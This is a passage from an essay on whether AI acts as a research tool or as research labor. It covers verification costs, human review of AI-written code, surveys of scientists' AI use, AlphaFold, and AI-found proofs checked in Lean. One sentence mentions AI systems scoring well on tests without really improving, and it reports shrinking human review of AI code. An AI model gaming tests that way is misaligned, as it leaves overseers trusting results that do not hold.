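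In this theory, a firm can safely give a task to AI if automating it costs less than paying a worker and verifying it costs less than the firm is willing to pay. Catalini and colleagues call the fraction of tasks that meet both conditions the verifiable share. They use it to explain why people adopted chatbots, image generators and short pieces of AI-written code first, since they can judge the output in seconds. They expect the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to verify to widen as AI takes on longer projects, because computing power grows much faster than the supply of experienced people.

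They conclude that the value of AI's work is "strictly capped" by the human capacity to verify it, but their formula for output implies a weaker limit. It multiplies AI labor by the verifiable share, then combines the product with human judgment at an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. If the verifiable share stays the same, output keeps rising as AI labor grows, even if people supply no more hours. In the simple model of hours per result, by contrast, every accepted result takes some of an expert's time, so expert hours strictly cap output. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether experts have to check every result or can approve a whole type of task and then let AI do it without further checks.

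The theory's definition of verification also makes the human role look more permanent than it may be. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program has to pass a standard test, Catalini and colleagues count it as work that AI can do and no longer as verification. Human verification is by definition whatever checking nobody has yet automated. The theory can explain why that remaining work is valuable, but not how much of it there will be. Catalini and colleagues expect it to shrink in many professions, because experts who correct AI systems also produce the data that developers need to automate the corrections.

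A more immediate prediction is that firms will spend too little on finding AI's mistakes if they bear only part of the cost of those mistakes. They may then use AI for tasks whose results nobody can afford to verify. If so, a shortage of experts will limit the amount of output that anyone has good reason to trust, without limiting total output.

### More code than people could review

Software companies record every change to their programs and who reviewed it, so their records are unusually good evidence of what happens when output grows faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted code changes per engineer within a year.

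The company almost reached this goal in ten months. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience with it. By the end, AI was writing about 90% of the changes. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. The changes also became larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The total number of code changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. They responded mostly by approving more changes without comment.

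| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an AI review | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, the number of changes that received a written human comment rose only about 1.7-fold, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month before and after. Careful human review therefore grew roughly in line with the number of people, as the simple model predicts. Output grew much faster because the company stopped requiring careful human review for most of it.

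If careful review had been essential, quality should have fallen, but He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop. The share of changes that undid an earlier one declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These short-term measures would miss undiscovered security flaws and code that will be hard to modify in five years. The developers also chose when to start using AI, so the size of its effect is uncertain. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new programs, where the gains were largest, so other companies would probably gain less.

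Review has also become thinner at the companies that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes made with AI and by 54% for changes with no sign of AI use, so trust in AI-written code can't fully explain the decline. One possible reason is that reviewers are spreading the same attention over more code.

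More work remains between an accepted code change and a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to measure how much of AI's effect remains at the end of the process.

| Measure | Effect of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Saved code changes | 180% more |
| Projects | 50% more |
| Released versions | 30% more |
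| Total use of apps in four marketplaces | no increase |

The 180% is the cumulative effect of three generations of tools, from those that autocomplete lines to agents that work by themselves. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links and estimate a σ of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At that value, if human effort made up half the cost of a release, adding unlimited AI without changing human effort would increase the number of releases by only about 26%.

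This is strong evidence that people still limit the production of software, but checking is only part of their work. They also decide what to build, combine the parts and prepare a release. The flat use of apps suggests that demand is another limit, because even a flawless program adds little if nobody wants another one. The σ of 0.25 is also not fixed. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers expect better AI to relieve some of these bottlenecks.

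### Experts checking a proof

A single wrong step can ruin a mathematical proof, so reviewers can't approve most of the work without reading it. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 23 November 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest set of cables that joins a group of towns. The paper's algorithm always finds this tree in time proportional to the size of the network. Earlier algorithms either took very slightly longer or relied on random choices.

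The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes three researchers' account of their work with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They say the model generated all the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then carefully verified the argument before simplifying and clarifying it.

This is the division of labor in the simple model, with a very large h. Aaronson's wife, Dana, had spent about two years on the problem. Suppose all three researchers worked full-time for two months to check and rewrite the proof. That would be half a year of expert labor, after at least four times as much had failed to solve the problem. AI would have replaced most of the labor even though experts checked everything.

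The researchers did two jobs here that are easy to confuse. They verified the proof to make sure the algorithm works, which a computer can now do, and they simplified it so that other people could understand it.

### What a Lean proof establishes

A proof written in the language Lean spells out every definition and step precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came before it.

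This removes most of the expert time required in the simple model. An AI system can keep revising a proof until the kernel accepts it, with no expert involved, so a low p requires more computing power instead of more human hours. Aaronson writes that Lean certifies a proof to a standard well beyond what journals normally require.

OpenAI's result on the Fourier transform shows how easy checking can become. The transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and MRI scanners, audio software and mobile phones use it. Since 1965, the standard method has been the fast Fourier transform, which needs about N log N operations for N samples. For a million samples, that is about 20 million operations, compared with a trillion for the obvious method. Nobody knew whether the log N factor was necessary.

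On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the fast Fourier transform (FFT) is not optimal. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains the result, which concerns linear circuits, where each operation multiplies each of two existing numbers by a constant and adds the results. OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform of N numbers needs at least about N times the square root of log N such operations, and that this number is also almost enough.

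The paper is 41 pages long and draws on another paper for some of its theory. Within a day, a blogger who writes as Ikesan had checked the Lean proof in ways that did not require following the mathematical argument. Rebuilding the proof took about four hours on a personal computer and showed that it had no gaps and used only Lean's three standard axioms. As a test, Ikesan also replaced the square root with a different exponent, and Lean rejected the altered statement.

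### What people still have to judge

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the formal statement may not mean what its readers think. If the definition of a circuit's cost had accidentally left out some operations, Lean could have certified a true but worthless theorem. So people have to compare the formal statement with the intended one, as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out about another OpenAI proof.

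This was easy for the Fourier transform, because OpenAI put the definitions and main statements in a short, readable file. Maier found that they match the paper. The paper also draws a conclusion about multiplying polynomials, which the Lean proof doesn't cover, so anyone who wants to rely on that conclusion has to check it in the traditional way.

The difference can be more important, as in a related OpenAI result whose Lean proof covered a special type of network but not the ordinary logic circuits that many computer scientists care about. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt the proof and then wrote a second one connecting those networks to ordinary circuits. Lean could check both proofs, but someone first had to notice that the second was missing.

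People also have to judge whether a correct result matters. The new Fourier result changes very little in practice. For a million samples, the new method would be four or five times faster at best. That estimate excludes the time a computer spends moving data, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The method may also require constants that are awkward to compute with. Maier expects MRI scanners and audio software to keep using the old algorithm.

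For theorists, the result is a major advance. They had been trying since the 1970s to prove that some specific calculation of this kind needs more than a fixed number of operations per sample, whatever the circuit's design. A proof checker cannot establish that this question was worth fifty years of effort.

Understanding a result takes time too. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson describes a dinner at which he and his colleagues were still trying to take in one AI proof when OpenAI released the next. They had little reason to doubt either proof, but they were short of the attention needed to work out what the proofs meant and what to do next. If AI systems can build on one another's results directly, this shortage of attention may not slow down mathematics itself, but it will limit how much of it people know.

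### How fields differ

Fields differ greatly in how quickly and cheaply someone can check a result. The times in this table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Field | Typical check | Time the check takes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a formal proof | Run the proof checker | Minutes to hours | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Software | Run the tests | Seconds to hours | Defects that nobody wrote a test for |
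| Training AI models | Train small models with and without the new idea | Hours to weeks | Whether the idea also works in a large model |
| New materials | Make a sample and measure it | Days | Whether the material is really new |
| Drugs | Run clinical trials | Years | Rare or late side effects |
| Economic policy | Compare places with and without the policy | Years | Other differences between the places |

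Formal mathematics is exceptional because its check covers every possible error in the argument, whereas a software test covers only the cases its author thought of. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) mentions an AI agent that wrote physics software under a physicist's supervision. The program passed its numerical tests, and someone who didn't know the physics would have accepted it, but the physicist noticed that one of the calculations was physically invalid.

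Progress in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to progress in medicine, where clinical trials take years however fast AI proposes new drugs. In the simple model, v is large and includes time that experts can't shorten by working harder. Better AI could still help by raising p. If one candidate in five succeeded instead of one in ten, each successful drug would require half as many trials.

Mathematics is a better guide to AI research, where a computer can test most results. But a good score on a test may still not mean a better model. People have to design tests that reward real improvements, and redesign them when AI systems find ways to score well without improving.

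A field can also move up the table if someone finds a faster check that predicts the result of the slow one, such as a laboratory measurement that reliably shows whether a drug will work in patients. AI could help find such checks. But people can trust a new check only after comparing it with the old one enough times, so in medicine the change would take years.

### Peer review when papers multiply

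Journals and conferences already check results by asking other researchers to review each paper, so the number of papers they can check depends on the number of researchers. Imagine a field with 1,000 researchers who submit 1,000 papers a year. If each paper needs three reviews and each review takes five hours, researchers spend an average of 15 hours a year on reviewing. If AI triples the number of papers, that becomes 45 hours. If half of those papers are rejected and their authors submit each one once more, to a journal that starts the reviews over, the average rises to about 68 hours.

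AI can deliver many papers at once. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial list on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, contains 188 papers that OpenAI had released by 7 October 2026. If one careful reading takes 40 hours, an expert working full-time would need nearly four years to read them all. Some come with Lean proofs, so reviewers can concentrate on what the results mean and why they matter. OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues", and reviewers have to find any issues in those papers by hand.

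Authors also have some of the incentives that Catalini and colleagues describe. Someone who submits an AI-written paper without checking it gains a publication if it is accepted, while the reviewers spend hours on it whether it is right or wrong. A low p therefore wastes mainly other people's time. Journals could shift the burden back to authors by limiting the number of submissions or requiring formal proofs, working code or complete data.

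They could also do what the software company did and have AI do most of the reviews. That would remove the limit on the number of papers, and AI reviewers may well catch errors that tired volunteers miss. But it would be harder to tell whether the change had worked. A software company often finds out within weeks that it must undo a faulty change, while a wrong result in a slow field can stand for years before anyone tries to repeat the experiment.

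## What scientists' use of AI shows so far

Three large studies published in the autumn of 2026 describe what working scientists do with AI. They are better evidence for the sceptic than the growth record is, because they are about AI rather than earlier machines. In nearly all the uses they describe, people run the projects and AI helps with parts of them.

### What each view predicts

If AI complements researchers, people will keep choosing questions, directing projects and judging results. AI will make their time more valuable, so laboratories will want more researchers. If AI substitutes for researchers, some projects will go from question to accepted result with hardly any human work, and a laboratory could finish more of these projects just by running more AI.

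| What one could observe | If AI is a complement | If AI is a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Who directs projects | People | AI, in a growing share of projects |
| Human hours per result | Fall, then level off | Keep falling towards zero |
| Effect of more AI with the same staff | Small after a while | Large |
| Demand for researchers | Rises | May rise for years before it falls |

Demand for researchers is the weakest of these tests. In Fourie's model, a research team keeps growing until AI does about 93% of its original tasks, so a hiring boom would be consistent with AI being either a tool or labor. Projects that AI completes without people would be much stronger evidence that it is labor, because only a substitute for researchers could complete them.

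### Seven hours a week

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines about 15 million anonymized interactions with Google's Gemini models, a survey of more than 600 scientists, and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized AI models, such as those that predict protein structures or the weather. Most of the team work at Google or Google DeepMind, and others are at MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing.

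Nearly half of the scientists in the survey use AI every day. On average they report saving just under seven hours a week, and they spend most of that time on more research. Someone who works 40 hours a week could then do the same work in 33, or about 21% more work in the same time. That would be a very good result for a new instrument, but it is far smaller than the tenfold speedups in the growth models.

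*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Peter Hall's article for Scientific American, reports that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later steps such as physical experiments and data collection. For 41%, the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu told the magazine that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output. He said 46% spend more than a quarter, which is more than an hour and 45 minutes for a scientist who saves seven hours.

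We would expect these results if research tasks depend on one another and AI has sped up only some of them. But a growing backlog of untested hypotheses does not show that AI is only a tool. If a laboratory hired ten theorists and bought no new equipment, its backlog would grow too, even though theorists are labor. The backlog shows that experiments are scarce, which limits how much extra research labor can achieve, whether it comes from people or AI.

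Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use general models like Gemini for analysis, coding and drafting, and specialized models for predictions in their own field, with little overlap. They describe the two kinds of AI as "complements" to each other, but this doesn't show whether either kind complements people.

The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves. They were recruited from online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented, and there was no comparison group working without AI.

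### Reading, writing and follow-up requests

OpenAI's study covers a narrower group in more detail. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed the messages of 1,819 academic scientists in a program that gives researchers free access to the company's leading models. All three authors work for OpenAI, Liao as a contractor. The scientists sent 580,186 messages about their research between 20 August and 22 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026).

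For the average scientist, 28% of these messages were for reading and learning, 27% were for writing, and 0.4% asked AI to carry out a whole research project by itself. That last category is the first place to look for people using AI as a replacement researcher, and it is close to zero.

Scientists also mostly keep control of the ideas. About 68% used AI to explore or refine a research idea, but in roughly 71% of the messages about ideas, the scientist supplied the question or idea for AI to work on. In 23%, the scientist asked AI to propose what to study. These figures come from 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. The 23% matters because choosing the question is the part of research that Charles Jones's account of computers leaves to people. Liao told *Nature* that it is an open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers.

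After about a third of requests, the scientist's next message asked AI to clarify, check or revise its answer. These follow-ups were most common in writing, at 38%, and within a given kind of task they were more common when the request needed more expertise. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that scientists stay involved in carrying out the research, but it is a rough measure. It leaves out checks outside the conversation, such as running the code or reading a cited paper, and it includes requests for clarification where nothing was wrong. Frequent follow-ups also don't rule out that AI is research labor, since doctoral students are research labor and their supervisors comment on a large share of their work.

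In a separate survey of 251 participants, the scientists estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. The ratio was highest for writing research software, at 2.83, and lowest for research administration, at 1.35. The most common complaint about using AI was the time needed to check and correct its output, which 45% mentioned.

OpenAI's figure of 1.9 is hard to reconcile with Google's seven hours. If it applied to a whole 40-hour week, the same work would take 76 hours without AI, a saving of 36 hours rather than seven. Part of the gap probably comes from the question, because the 1.9 averages eight research activities without weighting them by time spent. Part may come from the sample, because OpenAI's respondents had applied for extra access to AI and volunteered for a survey about it. This fivefold difference between two surveys from the same autumn is a good reason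 not to use either number in a growth model.

Critics have made similar points. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese report based on *Nature*'s coverage, quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville as saying that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. Others noted that an automated classifier sorted all the messages. This protected the scientists' privacy but meant that nobody could check the sorting by hand.

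One answer in the survey favors the other side. Asked what limits their research, 52% of respondents chose a lack of time or staff, 44% chose funding and 26% chose difficulty in validating or reproducing results (they could pick up to three). These respondents use AI heavily, so it has not ended the shortage of research labor. But a real substitute for that labor would relieve the constraint they report most often.

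### What AI does and what matters most

The third study is Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026). One of its lead authors is Benjamin Jones, whose task model separates better machines from newly automated tasks. The study uses about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026, some from the company's general interfaces and others from Claude Code, its coding agent. It compares each activity's share of sessions with its estimated share of scientists' research time.

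| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports a survey of 528 scientists in which ideas and hypotheses ranked first in importance for research results and data gathering ranked second. These are also the two activities for which scientists use Claude least, relative to the time involved. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence of faster discovery.

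The two gaps probably have different causes. Much data gathering is physical work that a language model cannot do, such as drawing blood or digging a trench. For ideas, Anthropic suggests that scientists may prefer to develop their own or may find AI weak at it, and that some of this work may have occurred in sessions the classifier labeled as something else. In Claude Science, a product made for researchers, ideas and hypotheses made up 8% of sessions, slightly more than their share of research time. The low figures may therefore reflect the product as much as what AI can do.

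Anthropic also rated how well AI can in principle do each research task. Tasks in the top fifth of this rating made up a share of scientists' Claude use two to four times as large as their share of scientists' working time. Scientists hardly used Claude for tasks in the bottom fifth, which include most physical work. Scientists seem to use AI more for tasks it can do well, so its use should spread to new tasks as it learns to do them.

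박정환's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's study, reports economic scenarios for statistics and computer science, two fields with little physical work. With AI's present abilities, research output in these fields would roughly double. If AI took over every step that isn't physical, output would rise 15- or 16-fold. Anthropic presents these figures as consequences of assumptions, not as forecasts. One limitation, according to the summary, is that language models produced most of the study's main measures, including the estimates of how scientists spend their time. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, the classifier assigned the right field in 83% of cases and the right task in 69%.

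### Predicted structures and measured ones

Language models have changed so fast that surveys from a single season are weak evidence of their lasting effects. AlphaFold has a longer record. In July 2021, biologists gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by its second version. Over the previous half century, they had worked out about 130,000 different structures by experiment, each of which could take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold's predictions were nearly as accurate as those experiments, and biologists could look them up. Working out protein structures was therefore a very good candidate for a laboratory task in which a machine could replace researchers.

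In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) looked for that replacement and did not find it. The rate at which biologists deposited experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had hardly changed since 2021. The number of papers reporting such experiments held steady, including in leading journals. Hill and Stein also found little sign of biologists moving to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. The evidence on that point is mixed, since Qian (2026), whom they cite, finds that experimenters do turn away from well-predicted proteins, especially those that few other scientists need.

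Biologists changed how they do the experiments more than how many they do. Turning measurements into a structure is much easier when they can start from a similar structure, called a template. In X-ray crystallography, a good template can supply the information about the waves that Max Perutz was missing, which held him up for sixteen years. Before AlphaFold, a biologist studying an unfamiliar protein often had no template. Since its release, the use of templates has risen sharply, mainly for proteins without a close relative of known structure. In these laboratories AI is clearly a complement to experimenters, because it makes their work more productive.

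*AI in Science: Evidence of impact from AlphaFold 2*, an Innovation Growth Lab report by Ampudia and Richardson, estimates how much more productive researchers are when they use AlphaFold 2. It compares research that used AlphaFold 2 with typical structural biology and with research based on other prominent advances of the same period. Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaFold, supported the work, but the lab kept control of the methods and the text. According to the blog post *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, the three comparison groups were based on leading work in AI, protein prediction without AI, and other methods of structural biology. Ampudia and Richardson matched AlphaFold users with similar researchers and compared how their output changed over time. Users deposited 45–49% more structures in the Protein Data Bank than the matched controls, and their structures were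 less similar to known ones.

Selection could explain part of this difference. Matching removes differences that appear in the data, such as earlier publications, but laboratories that adopt a new method early may have more money, better students or more ambitious leaders. Hill and Stein cite a 2026 study by Yu in which highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

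The total number of structures is another reason for caution. Suppose users had produced 40% of all structures before AlphaFold, and AlphaFold made them 47% more productive. The total should have risen by about 19%, but Hill and Stein found it almost unchanged. Perhaps the users were a much smaller group, everyone else slowed down, or the two studies count structures differently. If none of these is the full explanation, AlphaFold's true effect on its users is smaller than 45%. Ampudia and Richardson call their own findings inconclusive.

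Neither study suggests that AI has reduced experimental work, which makes this the sceptic's best single case. Hill and Stein caution that experimenters with permanent jobs may prefer to keep doing what they trained for, even where a prediction would be good enough. They add that experiments may still decline as predictions improve and biologists come to trust them.

Experiment counts also leave out much of AlphaFold's work. Of the roughly 570,000 well-documented proteins that Hill and Stein studied, only 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. Determining the remaining structures in the laboratory would cost more than $50 billion, at $100,000 each, so nobody was going to do it, and AlphaFold's predictions displaced no one. Basic research on the proteins that had lacked a structure then rose by 15–40% relative to the others, which suggests that missing structures had been holding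 it back. Early-stage drug research on them did not rise in the first three years, although the data are noisy. The next limit in drug discovery seems to be how little biologists know about what these proteins do.

### The sceptics' interpretation

The best-known version of the sceptical view comes from Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and adoption, in which people and organizations change how they work. Adoption sets the pace. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of people's work to become directing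 and supervising AI.

The usage studies fit this description well. Scientists quickly adopted AI for the tasks it does best, mostly kept choosing the questions themselves, and spent some of the time they saved supervising it. In interviews for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), 17 scientists told the research institute Ai2 what they want to verify and keep under human control. Verifying and controlling AI's work is the role that Narayanan and Kapoor predict for scientists.

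In a later essay, *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan asked whether producing research faster would help at all. The number of published papers has grown enormously over the past century without a matching rise in progress, so they doubt that producing papers is the bottleneck. They compare using AI to produce papers faster with adding lanes to a highway where a tollbooth is causing the delay. The growing backlogs in Google's survey look a lot like that kind of delay. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan still expected people to stay in control.

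AI companies describe their products both as research tools and as research labor. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), which announced the program from which the company drew its sample, promised to put "powerful tools" in researchers' hands while "keeping them in control". In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, from the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, reports the objection that companies now present AI as a discoverer rather than an instrument like a microscope, whereas new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools. This is a fair description of how science works, but it would still be true if AI systems did most of the collaborating. We would learn more about the economics from the number of hours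 people spent on the molecular biology discovery than from asking who made it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for laboratories, hospitals and other organizations that are slow to change. It is weaker for the good deal of research in which one person can adopt AI alone. A theorist, for example, can give a problem to an AI system without changing how an organization works.

### Why a substitute looks like an assistant at first

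A machine that will eventually replace people in a job usually starts by helping them do it. Calculating machines helped human computers before electronic computers took their jobs. A survey of human computers in the 1930s would have looked very much like the surveys of 2026. It would have found that the machines saved them hours, that they spent most of those hours on more calculation, and that their employment was growing.

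Scientists won't necessarily go the same way. Many tools, including the microscope, began by assisting scientists and still do. Early use looks the same whether a tool later replaces people or keeps assisting them, so this pattern is weak evidence either way. Whether AI becomes a substitute depends on whether it keeps moving into the tasks people still do, which a single survey can't show.

The studies also hide substitution by counting messages or sessions, which can represent very different amounts of work. Suppose four of every 1,000 requests ask AI to carry out a whole project that would have taken a person 20 hours, and the other 996 ask for ordinary help that saves five minutes each. The four projects would replace 80 hours of work, and the other requests would replace 83. The time savings are invented, but 0.4% is the share of whole-project requests that Liao and colleagues found.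 At that share, autonomous research could already account for almost half of the labor that AI supplies or almost none of it, depending on how much time each request saves.

Studies of chatbot conversations can also miss agents that work without conversation. Anthropic's study covers only personal subscriptions and excludes Claude Code sessions started by a program rather than a person, so it would not include an automated laboratory that calls Claude a thousand times a night. OpenAI's data include its coding agent, Codex, and Google's include requests that programs send to Gemini, so the gap differs across the three studies. But none of them covers AI companies' fast-growing use of agents in their own research.

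None of the studies can show whether science is moving faster, either. In OpenAI's survey, 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but that is only a prediction, and the hours saved are estimates by people who like the product. A fair test would compare similar scientists with and without access. OpenAI had a good opportunity to set one up in November 2026, when it opened applications for 50,000 more free subscriptions, but it chose to give them to the first eligible applicants. If it had chosen among eligible applicants by lottery, anyone could have compared the work of those who got a subscription with the work of those who didn't a year or two later.

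Averages over all of science also miss large differences between fields. If AI took over most of the work in one small field, the average would hardly move. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of the research sessions on Claude Code. When OpenAI asked its respondents to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, 31% of mathematicians and statisticians thought AI would bring it within three years, compared with 10% of engineers.

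## Where AI already leads research: mathematics and AI development

In the surveys of scientists, people direct nearly all projects. Mathematics and AI development are the main exceptions. In both fields, AI systems have taken some work from problem to result with little human help, and computers can test much of what these systems produce. The strongest evidence that AI supplies research labor therefore comes from these two fields.

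### The 3SUM and shortest-path hypotheses

The textbook algorithm for checking whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero takes about n² steps, and the one for finding the shortest route between every pair of n places takes about n³. For decades nobody could lower either exponent, and computer scientists came to assume that nobody would. They used these two assumptions, called the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses, to argue that many other problems are hard too.

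Both hypotheses are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives algorithms that solve the first problem in about n^1.9992 steps and the second in about n^2.9995. The gain has no practical use yet. For a list of a million numbers, it saves about 1% of the steps, and the new method's overhead would outweigh that saving. But many theoretical results relied on the two hypotheses and have now lost that support.

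Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm. An Anthropic employee was using an internal version to investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography. One task was to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that are secure only if a related problem is hard. Claude instead found a faster way to solve the related problem, first for typical cases and then for all of them. It produced 16 million tokens in the session without any human input. That is roughly six weeks of full-time work at the rate Chan and colleagues use, which is about 500,000 tokens for a research task with an eight-hour limit. But experts had spent far longer than six weeks on these problems without success.

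The method depends on matrix multiplication. Earlier researchers had reduced both problems to calculating selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Fast multiplication algorithms normally calculate every entry. Claude adapted a 1982 algorithm, built on a 1981 algebraic identity, to perform only the operations needed for the selected entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Their attempts allow an unusually direct comparison between an AI system and leading experts on the same problem.

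As with the spanning-tree algorithm, people did most of their work after the discovery. Anthropic shared the result with the two computer scientists in September 2026, under a confidentiality agreement. They simplified and strengthened it, and replaced one of Claude's steps with known conversions. They also designed a version that can answer questions about single entries as they arrive, which refuted three more conjectures for some cases. Claude helped them with the writing and figures, and with checking details. Once the paper was complete, an internal Anthropic model proved the main results in Lean.

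Claude relied on forty years of human ideas, as would any human who solved the problem. In the idea production function, those ideas belong to the stock of knowledge, A, on which all researchers draw, and the model supplied the labor that turned them into a new algorithm.

### Months of guidance for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the prime numbers. A formula predicts roughly how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis implies a tight limit on the formula's error. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes a statement in which he wrote that he had discovered it "working with Claude".

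Alpöge contributed much more than the employee whose session led to the 3SUM result. According to MoveTheNeedle.news's *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together. The work took months, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) describes a brilliant mathematician driving a deeply collaborative process, and concludes that current AI could not have found the proof by itself. His description is fair, and it makes the proof a case of AI complementing an expert. It is harder to say whether AI could have found the proof without Alpöge, because nobody has reported running the same search without an expert to guide it.

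An earlier result suggests that a model can need little guidance, at least on easier problems. In August 2026, Claude found a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the function at the center of the hypothesis. According to Anthropic, the employee in charge mostly sent encouragement, such as variants of "keep going", which seems to have helped because Claude had at first doubted that it could make progress. Claude then had other copies of itself review the proofs, search for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. It also downloaded 54 papers to check that the finding was new, and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Two Anthropic mathematicians, including Alpöge, examined the work.

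The table compares the three projects.

| Step | 3SUM and shortest paths | Zeta zeros | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | A person set a related task | A person set the task | Alpöge |
| Guiding the search | Nobody | A person, mostly with encouragement | Alpöge, for months |
| Finding the main ideas | Claude | Claude | Alpöge and Claude |
| Checking | Two computer scientists, then Lean | Copies of Claude, then two mathematicians | Lean |
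| Explaining | The two computer scientists, with Claude's help | Claude offered to write a paper | Nobody so far |

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Reading one line every ten seconds would take more than 23 years of full-time work. Alpöge also tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical language, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*).

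The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers used computers to check the proof in about a day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written programs checked the result. Two of those programs have been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof. The communities certified the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge's code also proves a more general version.

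On the same day, mathematicians could read a 940-page draft on the same problem by a person, Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. So AI was also doing some of a referee's work.

### Exotic spheres and single prompts

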